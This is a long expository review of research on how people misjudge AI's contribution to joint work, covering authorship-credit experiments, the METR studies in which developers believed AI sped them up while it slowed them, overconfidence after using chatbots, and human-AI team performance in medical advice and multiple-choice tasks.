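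A model can make a larger share of the decisions without being more capable. In simulated conversations, where language models also played the users, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions. Its share rose to 70% with the same models when the simulated users could give vague instructions. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the number of requirements created in a session and the quality of the result.

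### Counting actions in image editing

In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgments with a simpler record. Twenty people at a software company edited pictures with Roop, an experimental program in which an AI suggests changes to parts of an image. For each part, Roop added up the user's chat messages, previews and requests for similar options, plus a point for rejecting a suggestion and a point for applying one. It displayed the totals as a heat map. Roop automatically gave the highest rating to edits that the user had started.

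Before seeing the map, participants marked which parts of the image reflected their own decisions, the AI's, or both. The record reminded some of what they had forgotten. One participant had credited the AI with most of the changes to some buildings, but after seeing the opinions they had expressed about those buildings, they wanted to mark them as more of a joint effort.

But a count of actions does not show whether they succeeded. One participant argued with the AI at length about a road, then gave up and accepted its version. The record reminded them of a request they had forgotten, but they still credited the road mainly to the AI. Another had to correct the AI repeatedly while editing a street and felt they had done most of the hard work.

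Eleven participants also distinguished between deciding what to add and deciding how it looked. One, who had asked for zombies without having a particular kind in mind, objected to being credited with them on the map. A more detailed map would not solve this, because the participant and the AI had made different decisions about the same zombies.

The researchers described the map's colours in terms of human and AI creative effort, which encouraged people to read it as a judgment about who deserved credit. People might have objected less if the researchers had presented it only as a count of actions.

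Participants also compared Roop with a version in which the AI made no suggestions. Fourteen of the 20 felt they had contributed less to creative decisions when the AI suggested edits, although the images and aims also differed between the two tasks. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 486 people to different kinds of AI help, or none, for the same task of thinking of new uses for car sensors. An AI that rewrote people's ideas improved their quality but reduced people's sense of ownership, whereas an AI that asked questions improved quality without reducing ownership. So people seem to notice when an AI takes the lead, at least immediately afterwards.

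### Measuring originality from the finished text

Teachers and editors often have only the finished text, without a conversation log. For such cases, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, propose a measure called VOLM, which estimates how much of a text's content a language model would not have produced from the task description alone.

For a news article, the task description is the headline. A language model extracts a list of facts from the article and writes a new article from the headline and those facts. The researchers then calculate how surprising the new article is to a model that has seen only the headline, using the average log-probability of its *tokens* (words or parts of words). They do the same with a comparison article that the model wrote from the headline alone. Then they delete facts from both lists, stopping when the human article's reconstructions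 are no longer significantly more surprising than the comparison's. The score is:

VOLM = 1 − (facts remaining ÷ facts at the start)

If an article starts with 20 facts and the difference disappears when six remain, its score is 0.7. In a test on 100 news stories, the median score was also 0.7 for human-written articles, but 0 for articles the model had written from the headlines. The method scores only the model's rewritten versions, so the original wording matters much less. Translating human articles into German or Korean and back barely changed the results. A reporter who collects the facts and lets a chatbot write the article should therefore keep most of the credit.

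VOLM resembles the marginal contribution of a person who joins an AI already at work, but it measures surprise instead of quality. An invented quotation could raise the score, while an important point that the writer thought of independently adds nothing if the model would also have made it.

The score also depends on the judging model. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably rate fewer facts as surprising. Text from a different AI model scored above zero, so some of what VOLM counts as the writer's contribution may have come from another chatbot. Sharma and colleagues advise against using a score as proof of authorship or grounds for a penalty.

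### What a log can settle

Better records seem the obvious remedy when memory is unreliable and the finished text is ambiguous. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording which code came from an AI and which from a person. In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani propose a tamper-evident record for scientific work, with nine roles specific to AI. In 45 recorded sessions, CreditMap captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 under CRediT, an existing list of contributor roles for research papers.

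In *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for a workshop, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) doubt that such records can solve the problem. They argue that a log cannot show whether the person or the AI came up with the central framing of a problem, or whether the person could defend it when challenged. They also suggest that if an idea took shape over many exchanges, there may never have been a clear boundary between their contributions for the log to record.

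This is plausible when a person and a chatbot developed an argument together, but much less convincing for simpler contributions. Zindulka's participants claimed 62% of the AI-supported ideas they had written up themselves, and a log could have corrected many of these claims. The log still would not include anything the writer had thought of before typing.

People can agree on how a student used AI and still disagree about how much credit the student deserves. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to review two other students' AI conversations for an assignment. The assistants saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student 0 for the work and the other left the original mark of 100 unchanged.

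### Does withholding credit lower estimates of ability?

In the memory experiment, the chatbot had helped with half the ideas, but the error rates imply that participants would have put its share at about 40%. This is evidence against the hypothesis that misattributed credit inflates judgments of AI, at least for this mix of tasks.

The direction of the error depends heavily on who writes the final text. The same error rates give these estimates of the chatbot's share of the ideas:

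| Who wrote the sentences | Actual share | Share participants would report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, alone | 50% | 23% |
| Participants, with the chatbot | 50% | 58% |

People who ask a chatbot for ideas and then write the report alone will therefore tend to give the chatbot too little credit. If they supply the ideas and the chatbot writes the report, they may give it too much credit, and only this second error would inflate judgments of what the chatbot can do.

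The survey by He and colleagues found the most consistent reluctance to credit AI, but it is weaker evidence that people underestimate AI. Respondents discounted the AI's contribution most when it corrected spelling, which few people would doubt it can do, and they never estimated how well it would write alone. Still, if writers don't mention the AI, as in the postcard experiments, readers will attribute its work to the writers and may conclude that AI is less useful than it is.

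Zindulka's experiment could directly test whether mistakes about credit affect judgments of AI capability by adding one question. After the memory test, participants would predict how good the chatbot's ideas would be without human help, and half of them would see the log of who had contributed what before answering. A difference between the two groups' predictions would show that the mistakes affect these judgments. If there were no difference, something else would have to explain people's opinions of the chatbot.

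## Programmers who misjudged how much time AI saved them

It is easier to check how much time AI saved than where an idea came from. A programmer who thinks AI made a job 20% faster is estimating the AI's marginal contribution, and researchers can test that estimate by timing enough jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this at METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

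They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had over a million lines of code. The trial covered AI tools from February to June 2025 and went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and broke up any that would take more than two hours.
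2. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip then allowed or forbade AI for that task. Developers who were allowed AI could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screens, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported how long it had taken.
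5. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working times.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip prevented a common distortion. People with an AI assistant may split a job into more pieces or write longer code, which looks like higher output even if they achieve no more. An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), also avoided this by having every programmer write the same simple web server. It found a 56% speedup from GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. But as Becker and colleagues point out, writing a simple web server is unlike most programmers' daily work, and the model's training data probably included many examples.

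### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The average time was 34% longer with AI, but by chance those tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where "AI" is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 otherwise. The change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1, which came to 19%.

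| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it. Someone who believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes. The interval is wide, but even if AI lengthened tasks by only 2%, the developers' estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

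The same developers were fairly good at judging how long one task would take relative to another. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. They also reported their hours accurately. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. So they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, or misremembered their times once the study was over.

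### Why the tools slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear about the other ten. They warn that the sample was too small to be confident about any single cause.

Three of the five concern the match between the tools and the projects. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on kinds of work they had done before. The projects were large and complicated. Much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down, such as which odd line had to stay to keep older software working. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where to make a change.

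The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and every developer said they had to modify its code. When allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and did the work by hand.

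The fifth cause was overoptimism itself. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

The explanations that Becker and colleagues consider unlikely include outdated models, an unfamiliar editor and cheating. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. The one developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later corrected their reported experience to over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

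The researchers said in 2025 that better models might soon reverse the result, and that the tools of the time could already be useful on smaller or less familiar projects.

### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR published the estimates in February 2026, along with its reasons for not trusting them (METR, 2026).

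| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. The bigger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

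Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other eight, so it saves 18 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, it will find no saving. This is why METR thinks the true speedup may be larger than its estimates. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse, since it gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

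By late 2025, developers' expectations about which tasks AI would speed up seem to have been partly right, even though the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If the tasks that developers held back because they expected AI to help were more extreme cases of the same kind, leaving them out would have lowered the estimate.

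Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers set an AI agent to work on one task and did something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken. Others did not finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

### What workers say they gain

Surveys are cheaper than trials and do not require anyone to give up AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more *value* they produced with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

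A large gain in speed can add little value, because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of the day it would take by hand. But the researcher might not have made the chart at all without AI, and it may add little to the project.

METR thinks that even the figures for value may be too high, partly because of the 40-point error in its first trial. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers and did not. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains of any group, although they may have been overcorrecting or doing different work. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. It could inspect public results for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the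 people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when Becker's developers were working more slowly with it. The groups and the questions differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Some evidence suggests that programmers' own estimates of the time AI saves them are sometimes lower than estimates made by other methods. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output without AI. Dividing this by the time the staff spent gave a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. Several staff members also estimated their own savings for a few days,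 and every estimate was lower than the transcript-based figure.

The transcript method's estimates are probably too high, though, so the staff's own estimates may not have been too low. In most of the 34 cases with a human estimate, the model predicted a longer time than the human did. For one staff member, about 47% of the estimated hours came from work they would not have done at all without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that estimated the engineering effort behind the output of OpenAI's Codex, treats its own figures as an upper bound because engineers without AI would likewise have built less, or built something different.

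Another recent estimate is based on the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate what this would mean for researchers' total output, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled it. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, the assumption Becker's trial was designed to avoid. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

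AI therefore probably saves many programmers time now, perhaps a lot of it. Nobody has yet repeated the original comparison of believed and measured time savings with current tools, so it is unclear whether programmers still overestimate the savings, or by how much.

### Is this misattributed credit?

Measured by completion time, the AI slowed the developers down, but they believed it had sped them up. This is misattributed credit by the definition used so far, but it does not mean that they confused the AI's work with their own. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code, so they had a good idea of who had written what.

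The simplest alternative explanation is that the developers never revised their original belief. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and later estimated that it had saved 20%. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, lasting from minutes to hours, so they could compare only seven or eight tasks with AI allowed to about as many without it. Becker and colleagues needed all 246 tasks and a correction for difficulty to detect the slowdown. A developer could hardly have noticed it from personal experience, and it was not unreasonable to keep a belief that most experts shared.

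The work may also have felt quicker because it was easier. One developer said that using AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so they presumably found some benefit in it. The recordings also show slightly more idle time when AI was allowed, and a developer may not count minutes spent on social media as work.

AI may also have improved something other than speed. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, but this difference was not statistically significant, and more code is not necessarily better. If extra work explained the delay, developers who said AI had led them to take on more within a task should have been slowed more than the others, but they were slowed less. Better results would explain why developers liked the tool, but not why they misjudged its effect on their time.

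Finally, the developers may have given the AI credit for their own work. It is easy to remember the AI producing a hundred lines of code within seconds, but the half hour spent correcting them feels like ordinary programming. This explanation is plausible, but the trial provides no direct evidence because it did not ask developers how much of the work they credited to the AI. The following tests could help distinguish between the four explanations.

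| Explanation | Where the error should be largest | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers kept their earlier belief | Among those who expected the most from AI | Show them their logged times, then ask again |
| Less effort felt like less time | On tasks that felt easiest | Ask about effort and time after every task |
| AI improved the result instead | On tasks where the result improved most | Have reviewers grade the work without knowing whether AI was used |
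| Developers credited AI with their own work | Among those who overstate the AI's part | Compare their account of who did what with the recordings |

The developers overestimated how useful the AI was to them, which is different from overestimating what it could do alone. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often program the core of such tasks unaided, although they left out tests and documentation. An AI that capable can still slow down an expert who has to check all its output.

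### Overestimating oneself

People can also overestimate their own abilities after working with a machine. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found this in nine experiments on internet search. Participants who had looked up explanations online rated their ability to answer unrelated questions more highly than those who had not. The effect remained when both groups spent the same time and read the same content, and even when the search had turned up nothing useful. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active while answering the unrelated questions. General overconfidence did not explain the results, because searching did not raise people's opinion of all their abilities.

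In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things more highly than people who only read the same explanations. Both groups had the same information, so some of what the searchers credited to themselves must have come from the act of searching.

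The evidence about chatbots is weaker than headlines suggest. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested 246 Americans on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per problem. They solved 12.98 on average but thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.45 on the same problems. A statistical model suggested that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as large with AI as in that earlier sample.

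A second experiment included its own group without AI and offered participants a bonus for judging their scores accurately. The 245 people with ChatGPT solved an average of 13.31 problems and guessed they had solved 17.13. The 207 without it solved 9.71 and guessed 13.62. The groups overestimated by 3.8 and 3.9 problems respectively, so ChatGPT raised scores and guesses by about the same amount. This is good evidence that people who use AI overestimate their performance, but not that AI causes the overestimation.

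Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the relationship was weak. Overestimation correlated at about 0.2 with how well people said they understood the technology, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in how much they overestimated. The correlation with their self-reported skill in using AI was even weaker.

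In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants, before and after the test, how many of the 20 problems they would solve alone, how many the AI would solve alone, and how many they would solve together. The participants' answers, which are in a table of background questions, are the most useful numbers for judging capability.

| | Expected before | Believed afterwards | Measured |
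|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person alone | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (the earlier sample) |
| Together | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

Participants overrated the AI by about four problems. The answers vary too much for a 20-question test, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers, which could distort the averages. But the 59 participants who scored exactly 14 gave answers with a normal spread, and their estimate of the AI also rose from 16.5 to 17.7.

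Most of this error existed before anyone saw a problem, much as Becker's developers expected to save time before they started. Misattributed credit during the session could explain at most the additional 1.2 problems, and persuasive wrong answers from ChatGPT might also explain those.

### How one success can raise two opinions

Trust in a tool and confidence in oneself are not shares of a fixed total, so the same success can raise both. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that she can solve a certain kind of problem and, independently, a 50% chance that a chatbot can. Suppose also that they will succeed together if at least one of them can solve it alone. The chance of success is then 75%. If they succeed, she should update as follows:

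Chance that the chatbot can solve it = 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Chance that she can solve it = 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Both estimates rise, and neither increase is a mistake as long as she doesn't know who solved the problem. If she learns that the chatbot would have managed without her, the success is no longer evidence about her own ability, and her estimate of herself should fall back to 50%. She makes a mistake if she ignores this information or loses it, like the writers who forgot which ideas had come from a chatbot.

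When an AI gives a clear solution, students may mistake the ease of reading it for the ability to produce it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, a 2026 paper on AI tutors, cites older experiments in which people became overconfident when material felt easy to process. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that would normally prompt people to check their understanding. Students also have some reason to feel competent, because they asked the question and followed the answer, but they didn't solve the problem themselves.

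Experiments with chatbots have not clearly found this double effect. Fernandes's participants had a higher opinion of the AI after the session, but not of what they could do without it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, people in all five groups underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group that had ordinary AI help. This difference is in the direction one would expect if AI inflates self-confidence, but the differences among the groups were not statistically significant.

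## Human-AI teams whose partners were also tested alone

Researchers can measure how well each partner does alone by testing people and chatbots separately on the same problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

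Between August and October 2024, the researchers, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person judged one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and listing the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers in total. The researchers counted a list as correct if it included at least one condition that the doctors had named.

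They also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, with no user involved, and collected 60 answers per scenario.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with any of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | under 48% | about the same |

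The 48% figure is calculated from the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the model users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Overall, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Anyone who saw only the users' answers would think these models were poor at suggesting diagnoses. The models' solo scores were much lower for the course of action, and Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people who used it.

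### Where the correct answers got lost

To trace the losses, Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions the model mentioned. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone and in 69% of their conversations with users. The users' final answers included one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the solo tests and the conversations, and by at least 34 more between the conversations and the final answers.

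In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors deal with this by interviewing patients, who often don't know which symptoms are important.

But users were not to blame for all of the first loss, because the models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made correct suggestions, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

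The second loss happened when users chose among the suggestions. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, 39% of them correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some of this loss was inevitable, because a shorter list has fewer chances of including a correct condition.

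The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

The participants were acting out a scenario, without pain or fear. The models are now more than two years old, and Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether the people using them would do better too.

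### Teams compared with their better member

Human-AI teams often do worse than the better of the two partners working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The table shows how the teams did.

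| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve deciding between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but the average team did worse than its stronger member working alone. The result for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes. It differs significantly from the result for decisions, but not from zero.

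One of the included studies shows why it matters which partner was stronger. People used the same kind of AI help to try to spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and it added more to people's scores on hotel reviews (14 points) than on birds (9 points). But an observer who saw only the team scores would conclude that the AI was much better with birds.

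In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it directly, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The two examples fit this suggestion.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and few involved generative AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for generative AI as of October 2026, based on 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. Teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better of the two partners working alone (−0.35).

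The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because more than 90% of the comparisons did not include the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed errors. The analysis also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, so it probably contains few tests of the newest models. Still, it finds the same pattern as the 2024 analysis in an almost entirely different set of studies. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better than other teams, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

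### Separating solo ability from ability with AI

Average scores can't show whether the people who do well with AI would have done well anyway. Riedl and his co-author Ben Weidmann addressed this with data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The data they used covered 667 people, who first answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Each model was also tested on the questions by itself.

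The statistical model gives each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

Log-odds of a correct answer alone = θ − β

Log-odds of a correct answer with AI = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's ability alone and κ is their ability when working with the AI. β is the question's difficulty for people alone, and γ is how much the AI's presence changes that difficulty. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, in which 0 stands for 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%.

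Suppose a person with θ = 0.5 faces a question with β = 0.5. Alone, they have log-odds of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, or a 50% chance of answering correctly. If their κ is 1.2 and the question's γ is −0.3, they have log-odds with AI of 1.2 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 1, or a 73% chance.

Because κ describes how well a person does with an AI, it includes the AI's contribution. But everyone in a group used the same AI, so differences in κ within the group reflect differences between people. The model can estimate θ and κ separately because the same questions appeared in both conditions. Three solo answers are far too few to rank any individual, so Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the whole sample.

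The model predicted held-out answers much better with two abilities per person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, than with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Among people who had answered six questions alone, which allows a more precise estimate, it was 0.64, so the lower figure may exaggerate how separate the abilities are. Even in this group, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from solo ability. The variance in ability fell by 59% when people worked with AI, partly because the strongest had little room to improve.

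GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. (An earlier version, summarised on Riedl's website, gave 29 and 23.) When tested alone, GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, Llama 39%, and people 55.5%. With a person involved, the 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points. Someone who compared only the team scores would wrongly think that Llama was nearly as good as GPT-4o.

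Surprisingly, a model with 39% accuracy helped people who were right more often than it was. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just recognising its good answers. Practice does not seem to explain the improvement either, since a separate analysis that allowed for learning and fatigue gave similar results. The conversation itself may have helped. When Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment, in which people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

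Bean's participants could also reply to their models, but this did not help them name conditions. The task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it and a short list of answers to check, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and then compare diagnoses they may never have heard of. So the same kind of conversation can make a weak model look good or a strong model look bad, depending on the task.

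### Does reliance follow accuracy?

If people judged an AI by how often it was right, they would rely on it less after it had repeatedly misled them. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* distinguishes *trust calibration*, the match between a person's trust and what a system can do, from *reliance*, the act of depending on the system. To check calibration directly, researchers need to know how accurate the system is.

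Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, set the AI's accuracy themselves. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that students did not learn the correct answer after each conversation.

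| AI's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how often it persuaded students. The third experiment randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. On the last question, which the students had answered correctly and with great confidence, the AI argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of the students it had previously helped and 21% of those it had misled. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

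The students were somewhat sensitive to whether the AI was right. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the AI persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Without feedback, the students also rated the consistently helpful AI as wrong less often than the others, but this did not change how much they relied on it at the end.

GPT-4.5 could have answered the questions correctly if the researchers had asked it to. Students who had learned that it was always wrong thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations. Anyone who attributed the wrong answers to mistakes would underestimate what the model could do, even though they had judged its reliability correctly. Most chatbots are not instructed to mislead people, so these experiments show how people respond to a misleading AI, not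 how often ordinary users are misled.

Without feedback, people tend to trust AI too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people overestimated how often several older models answered correctly. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Feedback on joint work may not tell people whether the AI was right. Jones's students could work this out because the AI had argued for one of two answers. But a patient who learns that they chose the wrong treatment may blame a chatbot that had suggested the right diagnosis.

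Lack of feedback may also help explain why teams did so poorly in the 2024 meta-analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from that meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Where people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better (+0.30), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible.

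### Are solo scores artificial?

An AI system's score when tested alone may seem irrelevant if people will always use the system. *ai evaluation with humans* argues that researchers should stop pitting AI systems against people and measure how well the two work together.

There is good evidence that models' solo scores poorly predict what users will achieve with them. Chang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict how accurate people would be with it. Bean and colleagues also tested their models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

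A model's solo score also depends on the question format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared two ways of asking newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, how urgently a patient needed care. Five models averaged 63.6% correct in a rigid format that required a single-letter answer and 70.1% with more natural questions. Testing with the rigid format would make the models look weaker and their users' contribution look larger.

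These are good reasons to test teams as well, but solo scores are still useful. Without them, Bean's results would suggest that the models needed more medical knowledge. The solo scores make it clear that developers should first work on getting the right information from patients and helping them choose among the suggestions.

The people working with an AI also seldom stay the same. A team score reflects the particular people who took part, and it may change when a doctor replaces a member of the public or when a company lets the model work unsupervised. The hotel-review team's 69% would be a poor estimate for the same AI working with an expert or alone. The solo scores also show how much performance is lost by keeping a person in charge. There may be legal or ethical reasons to accept that loss, but people should know how large it is.

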